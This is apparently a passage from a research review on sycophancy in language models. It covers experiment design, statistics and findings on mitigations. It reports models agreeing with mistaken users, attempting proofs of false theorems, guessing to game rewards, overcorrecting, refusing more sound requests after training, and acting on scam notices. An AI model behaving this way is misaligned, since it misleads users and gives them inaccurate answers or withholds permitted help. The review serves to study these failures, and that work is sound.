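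Using judges from different companies helps, but they may share the same weakness. Researchers should also have people label a sample of replies from every condition, without telling them which model wrote each one. People disagree too. When four people labelled 48 replies for Gupta and colleagues, their average agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge model's agreement with the majority was 0.70.

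### Test prompts unlike the training prompts

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also show how much the test prompt matters. One of their models, trained to reason in Greek, reasoned in English 99.3% of the time when the questions were in English. But it never did so on 1,000 Greek questions, even when the prompt told it to. The Greek results alone would suggest that it had lost the ability to reason in English.

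When a test differs from a mitigation's training data in more than one way, the cause of a failure can be unclear. If a developer trains a model on short arithmetic conversations and tests it on long trivia conversations, a failure might come from the length of the conversations rather than the change of subject. Experiments on conditionalisation also found that a model can behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on prompts that resemble its training data. Each kind of task therefore needs test prompts that look like the training examples and others that don't.

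### A design that would separate the causes

No study described so far trains a model against sycophancy and varies only whether the model can check the answer. An experiment could do this by combining four kinds of task with three kinds of user and three versions of the model, which gives 36 conditions.

| Kind of task | Example | What the model can use to check |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputable | The greatest common divisor of 84 and 126 | Its own calculation |
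| Source in the prompt | The profession of a little-known cellist, with a biography | The biography |
| Known fact | The profession of someone the model reliably remembers | Its memory |
| Unknown fact | The profession of the same little-known cellist, with no useful source | Only the user's claim |

The user would propose the right answer, propose a wrong one or give no opinion. The experiment needs wrong proposals to measure sycophancy and right ones to measure overcorrection. Questions where the user gives no opinion show whether training reduced the model's accuracy in general. A further test could use the two-turn design, in which the user replies with either pressure or evidence.

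The experiment would compare an untrained model, a placebo model and a mitigated model. The placebo training should use the same questions, number of examples and training time as the mitigation, but leave out the users' opinions. The placebo model would then be trained on the same answers but not on disagreeing with users. Researchers should sort facts into those known and unknown to the model before any training, since training could change which facts belong in each group.

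Two of the task types can use the same questions about little-known people. In one, the prompt includes a biography that answers the question. In the other, it includes an equally long biography of somebody else. The question, the user's claim and the right answer stay the same, so this comparison comes close to varying only whether the model can check the answer.

For the other comparisons, researchers should match the tasks on the untrained model's accuracy when the user gives no opinion. Otherwise, they may mistake an effect of difficulty for an effect of checkability. Unknown facts are hard to match because the model almost never answers them correctly, but if it has two answers to choose from, it should get about half right by guessing. These questions could be matched with sums that the model gets right half the time when it must answer immediately but nearly always when it has room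 to calculate. Questions about known facts need to be matched with easier sums.

The untrained model should also agree with mistaken users at similar rates on each task. If it agrees with them on only 2% of sums, a mitigation has almost no sycophancy to reduce there. Matching the rates also makes changes easier to compare. A mitigation that cuts sycophancy from 40% to 20% on sums and from 10% to 5% on trivia halves it on both tasks, but the drops are 20 and 5 percentage points.

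Researchers should count agreement, genuine correction, refusal and replies that never commit to an answer separately, rather than scoring each reply only as sycophantic or not. Otherwise, a mitigation that replaces sycophancy with another failure can look successful. Replies that reject the user's answer but give another wrong one also need their own count. Whether refusal is a failure depends on the task. Declining to calculate a simple divisor is a failure, but admitting ignorance may be the best response to a question about an unknown person.

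Before training anything, researchers should check that their tests can detect the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) ran its tests on a model already known to be misaligned, with a rule set in advance to stop if fewer than 15% of the model's replies counted as misaligned. Tests for sycophancy could be checked on a model trained on the reversed reward, even though that model is a poor baseline.

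### Calculating the effect of checkability

Let *Y* be the share of replies that agree with a mistaken user. The effect of the mitigation on one kind of task is

effect = *Y*(mitigated) − *Y*(placebo)

The effect of checkability is the difference between two such effects, which statisticians call a difference in differences:

*D* = [*Y*(unknown, mitigated) − *Y*(unknown, placebo)] − [*Y*(recomputable, mitigated) − *Y*(recomputable, placebo)]

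Suppose the placebo model agrees with mistaken users on 42% of unknown facts and the mitigated model does so on 55%, an effect of +13 points. On sums, the rates are 41% and 5%, an effect of −36 points. The difference between the two effects, *D*, is 13 − (−36) = 49 points.

A large *D* does not by itself mean that the mitigation backfired. If sycophancy fell by 30 points on sums and by 5 on unknown facts, *D* would be 25 points although the mitigation helped on both. The results support the claim that a mitigation backfires where the model can't check the answer only if both *D* and the effect on unknown facts are above zero. Researchers can use the same formula for overcorrection by replacing *Y* with the share of correct users whom the model contradicts.

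### How many questions are needed

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in errors from 20% to 25%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, the number needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual answers vary.

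Detecting a difference of 5 points between two kinds of task takes about twice as many questions, because *D* combines four uncertain rates. If errors stay at 20% in the other three conditions, the term in brackets is 3 × 0.16 + 0.1875 and *n* is about 2,100 per condition. Some of the existing evidence, including the TruthfulQA results on rational updating, comes from far fewer questions.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by giving every version of the model the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that this removes some of the variation caused by questions that are easy or hard for both models. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the first estimate falls to about 550 questions and the second to about 1,050. The size of the reduction depends on the correlation, which researchers can estimate with a small trial.

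A thousand sums made from 50 templates provide less information than a thousand unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for related questions in one reading test made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, about three times as large. A researcher would need about nine times as many groups of questions like these to bring the standard error back down to the original figure.

With 36 conditions and several outcomes, some differences will appear by chance, so researchers should name their main comparison before they see the results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can calculate the sample size needed and correct for the number of comparisons.

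### Why the training must be repeated

Testing a trained model on more questions measures that model more precisely, but it can't show whether another run of the same training would give the same result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The three runs had average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, so they withdrew five conclusions.

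The standard deviation across those runs was 4.4 points. If a study trained one placebo model and one mitigated model with that much variation, the standard error of the difference between them would be √2 × 4.4 = 6.2 points, even with unlimited questions. A 5-point backfire would be smaller than the uncertainty. The number of training runs needed for each version is

2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × 4.4 / 5]² ≈ 13

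This figure is rough because three runs give a poor estimate of the variation. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and at the lower end four runs would be enough. Ishikawa and colleagues found much less variation. Across their five pairs of runs, the standard deviation of the difference in sycophancy scores was 0.2 to 0.5 points, so a 5-point effect would have been obvious.

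Comparing two kinds of task within each run removes only the variation that affects both equally. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's worst run, the logic score was about 20 points lower than in the other two runs, while the combined score on maths and common sense hardly changed. If a study had trained only that model, the result could have looked like harm confined to one kind of task. A few placebo runs would show how often this happens before researchers run the full experiment.

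## Whether the harm follows the line between checkable and factual tasks

The checking view predicts that a mitigation will help on tasks the model can check, such as finding greatest common divisors, and do harm on questions about facts it doesn't know. Under the other two views, a mitigation could do harm on either kind of task. Several studies trained models on one kind and tested them on the other, or tested both kinds after the same training. Most weren't designed to study ways of reducing sycophancy, so each provides only part of the comparison.

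### Maths training and unanswerable questions

Reinforcement learning on maths problems can make a model less likely to respond that a question has no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They then gave the models two sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains maths word problems that lack a solution, often because a necessary number is missing. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

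After the training, all four models answered "I don't know" less often on both kinds of question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. Three of the four trained models declined to answer fewer than 10% of the SelfAware questions.

The loss on word problems fits poorly with the checking view. A model can discover that a number is missing by reading the problem, so the task is internally checkable, and it is on the same subject as the training. The reward offers a simpler explanation. A right answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0. A guess with probability *c* of being right therefore earned *c* points on average, compared with 0 for declining. Ordinary maths training isn't a mitigation, so this harm isn't backfire, but it shows that training can damage a judgement the model can make.

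*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss in larger models. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, with the chat models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell on maths and science questions as well as general ones. For some of the maths questions, the researchers kept only the final sentence, which left almost nothing to calculate with, and the models often invented the missing details.

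Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the published checkpoints of Tülu 3 to find out which stage of training was responsible. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on maths and checkable instructions, then reduced abstention. This is better evidence about the cause than a comparison of two finished models, but the earlier stages included training examples from one of the benchmark's sources, which may have inflated their results. The judge, a small language model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

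The models seem to keep at least some of their ability to recognise unanswerable questions after the training. Their written reasoning contained more doubt than their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain when it isn't. In signal-detection terms, the training may have moved the threshold for saying "I don't know" more than it reduced *d*, the model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

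### Adding unanswerable maths to the training

Shi and colleagues also tested a mitigation. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave 1 point for answering "I don't know" to those. The new examples were all maths, so the factual questions test whether the effect of this training carries over beyond maths. In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from ordinary maths training and the second from training with the unanswerable problems.

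| Model | UMWP, declined | SelfAware, declined | GSM8K, correct | AMC 2023, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

AMC 2023 contains competition problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K. The problems in both sets have answers.

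The effect of the training carried over to factual questions. In three of the four models, abstention rose more on these questions than on the maths problems that resembled the training data. Mitigations learned on checkable tasks therefore do not always fail on factual ones.

The 94% and 99% results are less impressive than they look, because Shi and colleagues tested no factual questions that have answers. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on SelfAware. We can rule this out for maths, because Qwen2.5-7B declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems and still solved 88% of the school problems. For facts, we know how often the models declined when they should have, but not how often they declined when they shouldn't have, so we can't calculate *d*. The training might have taught the models to recognise unanswerable questions of any kind, or to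 decline whenever a question wasn't maths.

SelfAware's questions also differ from the unknown facts that matter to the checking view. Nobody knows where all aliens are located, and a model may recognise such a question by its type, but a question about a little-known cellist looks just like one about a famous cellist. Kirichenko and colleagues left SelfAware out of their benchmark because its questions call for abstention for several reasons and aren't labelled by reason.

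The reward itself gives some reason to expect too much declining. Suppose the model believes that a problem has a probability *u* of being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability *c* if it had an answer. Answering then earns (1 − *u*) × *c* on average and declining earns *u*, so declining pays when

*u* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

A model that could not tell the two kinds of problem apart would treat every problem as having a 10% chance of being unanswerable, so it would do best to decline any problem it could solve less than about 11% of the time. If half the training problems were unanswerable, it would do best to decline everything.

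Shi and colleagues trained models on a half-and-half mixture, and Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable maths fell only from about 55% to 45%, so it could evidently tell most of the problems apart. But even with the 10% mixture, accuracy on the competition problems fell by 3 to 10 points in all four models. That test has only 40 problems, so 8 points is about three of them, and the scores don't show whether the models declined the problems or got them wrong. Faulty training data might explain some of the loss, since about 13% of the altered problems in a manual check failed to meet the standard. Still, the clearest harm from this mitigation was on maths.

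### Warmth training

A study of models trained to sound warmer comes closest to showing harm on factual tasks without harm on maths. The training wasn't a mitigation, because it wasn't meant to remove a bad habit. The results can show how the effects of training spread from one kind of task to another, but they can't show a mitigation backfiring.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o had first rewritten the assistant's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. After fine-tuning, all five models made more errors on four sets of questions with objective answers.

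| Test | Rise in errors, percentage points |
|---|---|
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo, conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 4.9 |

The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise on plain questions was 7.4 points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 points when the user proposed a wrong answer. It was 12.1 points when the user both made an emotional remark and proposed a wrong answer.

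The same models did about as well as before on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to maths. The exception was the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

The controls make it unlikely that fine-tuning alone caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Across the test conditions, these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in their error rates only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

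Cold training made the 70-billion-parameter Llama somewhat more accurate, so using it as a baseline has the same weakness as using a reversed reward. But the warm models also did worse than the original models.

The results only partly fit the checking view. As it predicts, the models calculated as well as before and did worse on TriviaQA. But it also predicts worse results on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge, and four of the five models did as well on MMLU as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth changes how models weigh accuracy against other aims in open-ended conversation, and they leave open which features of a task lead to this change. MMLU scores may have held up because a multiple-choice test gives a warm model little room to be agreeable.

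The maths test, GSM8K, was also easier than the factual tests. Ibrahim and colleagues added sad remarks and wrong answers to the four sets of factual and medical questions, but used the maths problems only in their plain form. If they had made the same additions to the maths problems, warm models might have accepted a sad user's wrong sum as readily as a wrong capital city. Errors rose least on general trivia, and one of the largest rises was on medical exam questions, which often describe a case the model has to reason about. We would not expect that order from a simple division between calculation and recall.

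### Sycophancy about theorems

Models can be very sycophantic on hard maths problems. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, took problems from 2025 competitions and altered each one into a plausible but false statement. For example, they changed a problem about finding the difference between two areas into one about proving that the difference was 40. After an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked the statements, 501 remained. A reply counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and tried to prove the false statement.

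GPT-5 accepted the false statement on 28.5% of the problems, the lowest rate of the eleven models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 70.1%. Newer models may well do better, but how each model's rate varies between problems is more relevant to whether being able to check the answer matters. Petrov and colleagues compared the proof problems that a model could solve in their original form with those it couldn't. GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false statements based on problems it could solve and 47.2% of those based on problems it couldn't. For Gemini 3 Pro the rates were 32.2% and 54.8%. GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4 showed little difference.

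All of these statements can be checked in principle, so a division between maths and facts would class them all as safe. Yet most models were considerably more sycophantic when they couldn't do the maths. This supports the more careful version of the checking view, that what matters is whether a particular model can check a particular claim. That view doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the models still accepted many false versions of theorems they could prove.

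Petrov and colleagues argue that the models aren't simply mistaken about what is true. When they told the small model Qwen3-4B to prove the negation of each false statement, it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. This shows that the instruction determined which side the model tried to prove, but not that the model could distinguish the true side from the false one, because a model that tried to prove whatever it was given would behave the same way.

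Fine-tuning helped only a little. Petrov and colleagues generated more than 30,000 replies with Qwen3-4B, kept those in which it either disproved a false statement and recovered the original or attempted a valid problem, and trained it on a selection of them. Nine in ten of the selected examples dealt with false statements. Sycophancy fell from 55.5% to 50.9%, a difference of about 23 problems out of 501. The margin of error on that drop would be about 6 points if the two models had been tested on separate sets of problems. It is probably smaller because both were tested on the same problems, though they don't report a paired test. The model also solved more of the original problems, 37.9% compared with 33.6%, so the training didn't visibly harm its maths.

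The model had more ability to check than the fine-tuning brought out. Telling it to validate the problem first reduced sycophancy to 43.7%, and having it repeatedly review its own solution reduced it to 43.1%. Adapting that review procedure to detect false statements reduced the rate to 32.1%. The fine-tuning may have helped little because its examples came from cases in which the model had already succeeded, so they included few of the problems on which it usually failed.

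The fine-tuned model mostly improved at noticing that something was wrong, but often still failed to recover the correct theorem. This failure is milder than the one on greatest common divisors, where inoculated models stopped agreeing but almost never gave the right answer. Petrov and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model on factual questions, so its results cover only checkable tasks.

### Training on synthetic errors

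In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore wrong answers from the user or from fabricated earlier assistant replies, then tested them on new subjects. Even strong models are vulnerable to such answers. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, which contain everything needed to find the answer, a user's wrong suggestion reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 39% on average.

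The training used three small models and ARC, a set of school science questions. One version of each model was trained on questions with wrong answers inserted into the conversation, and the other had ordinary reinforcement learning on the same dataset. The second version is close to the placebo needed to test for backfire. The table shows accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

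| Model | Test | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ARC | 57.0% | 67.5% | 87.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU-Pro | 18.4% | 17.8% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GPQA | 11.6% | 4.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ARC | 71.6% | 14.4% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GPQA | 7.1% | 8.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | ARC | 92.3% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 57.4% | 60.3% | 56.5% |
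| Qwen3-4B | GPQA | 36.4% | 34.9% | 34.3% |

Qwen2.5-3B's MMLU-Pro scores are missing because the paper gives identical figures for the model's trained versions under two test conditions, which is probably a copying error.

The benefit carried over to new subjects in the two weaker models. It also carried over in a second experiment on social reasoning, where training on questions about what people think and believe improved answers about their motives. But the paper's average gain of 60% when users made mistakes is misleading because it is measured against ordinary training. That training had cut Qwen2.5-3B's ARC score from 71.6% to 14.4%, so almost any method would have compared well with it.

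Some of what carried over may be a shortcut, in which the model rules out whatever the user suggests and guesses among the rest. On GPQA, which has four options per question, this scores 33.3% without any knowledge of science. A model that copies the user's wrong answer scores below the 25% it would get by guessing, as both weaker models did before training. Gemma scored 22.2% after training, and 33.8% when the wrong answers appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies, so the shortcut could account for its improvement on GPQA without any checking. The shortcut can't explain the results on ARC, where the scores are far too high, or much of the gain on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have more than four options.

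The main results after training cover only cases where the suggested answer is wrong. A model that had learned to avoid any answer named in the conversation would therefore do well on every row of the table, but it would also contradict users who were right. This would be the same overcorrection that the reflection-trained model showed on divisors.

Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, scored 3.8 points lower on MMLU-Pro after training with errors than after ordinary training, a difference of about 450 of the 12,032 questions. With preference training, it scored 4.1 points lower. With wrong answers in the assistant's earlier replies, the losses were 1.7 and 1.1 points. The model did worse in all four comparisons, and the test is large enough that the choice of questions probably didn't cause the bigger losses, although variation between training runs might have. This fits the definition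 of backfire, since the model became slightly worse than a suitable control at resisting wrong answers on new subjects. It doesn't show whether the harm differs between checkable and factual tasks, because MMLU-Pro mixes calculation with recall and Nam and colleagues give no separate scores for the two.

Another test used 50 GPQA questions to check whether models give way to a wrong suggestion more often on questions they find hard. A model's accuracy without a suggestion was only weakly related to its accuracy after seeing a wrong one, which conflicts with the results on theorems. However, the questions were too hard for most of these small models, and we would expect a weak relationship if they could reliably answer only a few.

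### Training for broadly good behaviour

The largest of these experiments shows the least sign that the harm differs between checkable and factual tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI that replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that reward traits such as honesty, admitting uncertainty and openness to correction. A control model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

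The trained model did better by an average of 9.1 percentage points across 53 tests of honesty, deception, safety and health advice that the researchers had not used in training. It improved on 44 of them. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues also list sycophancy among the improvements, though that test concerns users' opinions more than facts.

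Two further experiments tested whether the benefits spread between subjects. A model whose 5% consisted only of health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On one of these, which measures whether the model cheats on impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, still improved on health questions, including some graded with criteria written by doctors. Health advice depends heavily on outside facts, while a model can often tell from the task itself that a coding problem is impossible. The benefits therefore seem to have spread in both directions between factual and checkable tasks.

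To check that the reward was responsible, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. That model improved significantly on none of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. This is a better control than most studies of mitigations have, because only the reward changed.

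A drawback of the training was that it raised the model's refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusals do not explain all of the gains, because the trained model also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when compared only on the questions that both models answered. Its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 66.2% to 71.0% on competition maths, though the maths gain could be chance.

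Jagadeesh and colleagues prefaced health questions with instructions to behave like a bad medical adviser. The control model's average score fell by 0.251, and the trained model's by only 0.119. Instructions to be a careful adviser raised the two models' scores by almost the same amount, 0.088 and 0.093. The trained model had become less responsive to the bad instructions while remaining about as responsive to the good ones. Following an instruction is different from weighing evidence, but this result is evidence against a shared mechanism that makes a model less responsive in general whenever it becomes more resistant to one kind of influence.

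These results don't establish that mitigations are safe for both checkable and factual tasks. The mitigation tested here covered twelve subject areas and rewarded openness to correction along with honesty, so the model had less opportunity to learn a shortcut than it would from a thousand divisor problems with the same kind of user. The researchers also didn't sort their tests by whether the model could check the answer, and three significant losses are too few to reveal a pattern.

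### Difficulty, format and familiarity

These results count against a sharp line between checkable and factual tasks. Maths training reduced abstention on both kinds of task, and unanswerable maths problems restored it on both. The retraining results on rational updating also count against a sharp line, since anti-pressure training harmed one Llama model more on algebra than on obscure facts. The warmth study is the best evidence for a line, but its MMLU result doesn't fit one.

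The studies don't rule out a weaker relationship, in which harm is more likely the less able a model is to check a claim. They can't settle this because checkable and factual tasks differ in too many other ways.

Difficulty is probably the most important of these. GPT-5's sycophancy rate on theorems differed by 26 points depending on whether it could solve the original problem, even though all the problems were maths. In the warmth study, GSM8K was easy for most of the models tested, so slightly less careful reasoning might not have noticeably lowered their scores.

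Answer format can have an effect nearly as large. Petrov and colleagues compared proof problems with problems that have a single final answer, matching the two groups on how often each model solved them. Qwen3-235B was 22.5 points more sycophantic on proofs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 was 18.3 points more sycophantic on final-answer problems. Both differences exceed the roughly 12 points that could be chance with only about 92 proof problems per model left after matching. Format may also explain why warmth did harm on open questions but not on MMLU.

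Familiarity is harder to measure. A model may decline a question about aliens because its training data included many texts that treat such questions as unanswerable, not because it checked its own knowledge. The training data may also have included popular maths problems, in which case the model can recall the answers without calculating them. Both effects would make a task look more checkable than it is.

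The most useful missing experiment would train a model only on factual tasks. Most of the experiments that looked for effects across the two kinds of task trained the model on maths or a mixture. If a model trained against sycophancy on sums starts contradicting correct users about obscure facts, the result doesn't help us choose between the explanations. The checking view predicts it because the model can't tell who is right, and the shortcut view because contradicting everyone worked in training.

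Suppose instead that developers trained a model on factual questions it can't answer, with users who are usually wrong, and then tested it on sums with users who are right. If being able to check answers protects the model, it should still accept the correct sums, even while it contradicts correct users about facts. If it has learned to contradict any user who proposes an answer, it should reject the correct sums too, even though it could verify them. Adding the two-turn test with real evidence would show whether the model had also become less likely to correct itself, as the shared-machinery view predicts.

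Even this comparison varies the subject matter and format as well as checkability. The 36-condition experiment avoids that by pairing the same question with a relevant or an irrelevant biography. If a mitigation did more harm than a placebo only when the biography was irrelevant, and this held across several models and training runs, that would be strong evidence that the harm follows the line between checkable and factual tasks. If the mitigation did as much harm when the biography contained the answer, checkability would not determine where mitigations backfire.

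## Whether better data or outside evidence removes the harm

Each explanation of backfire suggests a different repair, so trying the repairs also tests the explanations. If models can only correct what they can check, filtering out training facts the model doesn't know, or supplying evidence about them, should remove the harm. If the same mechanism produces both good and bad changes to an answer, training on a balance of cases where the answer should and shouldn't change should help only partly. If the training objective is at fault, the best repair should be to reward right answers on data where no shortcut earns the reward.

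These tests overlap, so the shared-machinery view and the shortcut view can both explain the same success. For instance, adding examples of users who are right gives a model practice in accepting good claims, but it also keeps the model from scoring well by contradicting everyone.

### Removing claims the model cannot judge

The filtering repair dates to Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiments with Flan-PaLM. They turned labelled texts from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, for example that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim.

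Before training each model, the researchers removed the users' opinions from 100,000 examples and asked the model whether each claim was true. They dropped every example that the model got wrong. They reasoned that if a model can't tell whether a claim is true, it can't learn to ignore the user's opinion and may instead learn to agree or disagree at random.

The training data contained no maths, but the test consisted of 2,500 false sums that a user endorsed. A 62-billion-parameter model rejected nearly all of them when its training data was filtered, but behaved erratically when it was not. This is some of the best evidence for the checking view, because the two versions differed mainly in whether the model could judge its training examples. But the harm appeared on sums that the model could easily reject when no user endorsed them. Training on claims it could not judge damaged its behaviour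 on a task it could check, which a distinction between checkable and uncheckable test questions would not predict.

The filter did not help the 8-billion-parameter model, which always agreed with the false sums. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had passed the filter by guessing. If a model knows 20% of the claims and guesses between two possible answers for the rest, the filter keeps the 20% it knows and half of the other 80%, so two thirds of the remaining examples are lucky guesses. If the model knows 80% of the claims, that share falls to 11%. Asking each question several times, as Gekhman and colleagues did, would remove more of the guesses.

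The test had no correct sums, so a model that rejected every sum would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues tried some correct sums in preliminary experiments, but the models could not consistently recognise them as correct, even without a user's opinion. Some of the improvement may therefore be overcorrection that the test could not detect.

Later work suggests the filter is not always necessary. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applied the same approach to SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and apparently kept every training question. The share of true-or-false answers that changed when a user gave an opinion fell from 24% to 1%. The questions covered general knowledge, and before this training the model got about 80% of them right even under pressure, so there were probably few claims it didn't know that the filter would have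 removed.

### Pairing false notices with genuine ones

Another repair is to train on cases where the model should object and cases where it should not. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tried this with assistants that act on messages by submitting forms or sending payments. Before any training, five models carried out 27 to 99% of the harmful requests in false notices they had just rated untrustworthy, so recognising a false notice was not enough to stop them.

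The researchers fine-tuned two of the models on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. In one false notice, a university announces a sudden closure and demands that students reapply for financial aid by 5 PM. The user asks the assistant to submit the form, and in the target reply the assistant declines and suggests verifying the message. The matching genuine notice invites students to register for a volunteer fair, and in that target reply the assistant submits the registration.

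A control version of each model received the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. Kanaan and colleagues tested the models on 204 real attacks, drawn from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. They ran the tests with and without first asking the model to rate the message's credibility.

| Test | Attacks acted on, untrained | Attacks acted on, genuine notices only | Attacks acted on, both kinds | Genuine requests completed, both kinds |
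|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.0% |

The untrained models completed 97.5% of the genuine requests. Training on genuine notices alone made both models more willing to act on attacks, so one-sided data did harm in this direction too.

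Kanaan and colleagues judged the fine-tuned models only by their actions, but we can use the reported rates to roughly estimate *d*, the ability to tell false notices from genuine ones. If we count declining to act as an objection, *d* rises whether or not the models rate the message first. When they do, it rises from about 1.2 to 2.4 for Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma. Both models therefore became better at separating the two kinds of notice, but Gemma also became more distrustful, failing to complete 16% of genuine requests when it rated them first.

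A warning in the prompt had a less selective effect on another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. It reduced harmful actions from 29% to 7% but also cut completion of genuine requests from 89% to 48%. By the same calculation, *d* fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, even though the warning made the model's credibility ratings more accurate.

The fine-tuned models may have learned to recognise something narrower than falsehood. The false notice about financial aid has a deadline and a threat, and the invitation to the volunteer fair has neither, so a model could tell the two apart by tone. About three quarters of the false training notices concerned consumer finance, technology, disasters or health scams. The study doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models would reject a calm message that gives the wrong room for a meeting.

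The protection also depended heavily on the rating question, although the training never included it. Without that question, Llama's results varied so much across three training runs that there may have been no benefit over the control.

### Judging weak evidence

A model can also learn to object to a claim because the evidence for it is poor. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) gave models analyses with common statistical faults, such as a survey that most people did not answer, and told them to act on the conclusions. The right response was to refuse and explain the fault.

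The study compared four models. One was the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B, and another was an existing model of the same size trained for general reasoning. Yin fine-tuned the third on examples of good judgement, then trained it with reinforcement learning that penalized rejecting sound claims. Yin trained the fourth the same way, but shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched their claims.

| Model | Refused faulty claims when told to act | Refused faulty claims when asked to evaluate | Refused sound claims |
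|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 25% | 75–85% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning model | 10% | 60–75% | 28.5% |
| Trained on matched answers | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 5% | 7.5% | 91.1% |

The shuffled model is a useful control because its training contained the same claims and answers as that of the model with matched answers. It learned to refuse almost everything, while the matched model learned to refuse selectively. The shuffled model still scored low on faulty claims because raters looked for the right reason, and it had learned reasons written for other claims.

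The ordinary model could already find most of the faults when asked to evaluate a claim. Training mainly made it use that ability without being asked, much as the credibility question did for the notices. This supports the version of the checking view in which a mitigation works by getting the model to use an ability it already has. But the trained model almost never checked numbers or calculations explicitly, so it may have learned to recognise five familiar kinds of fault by their appearance.

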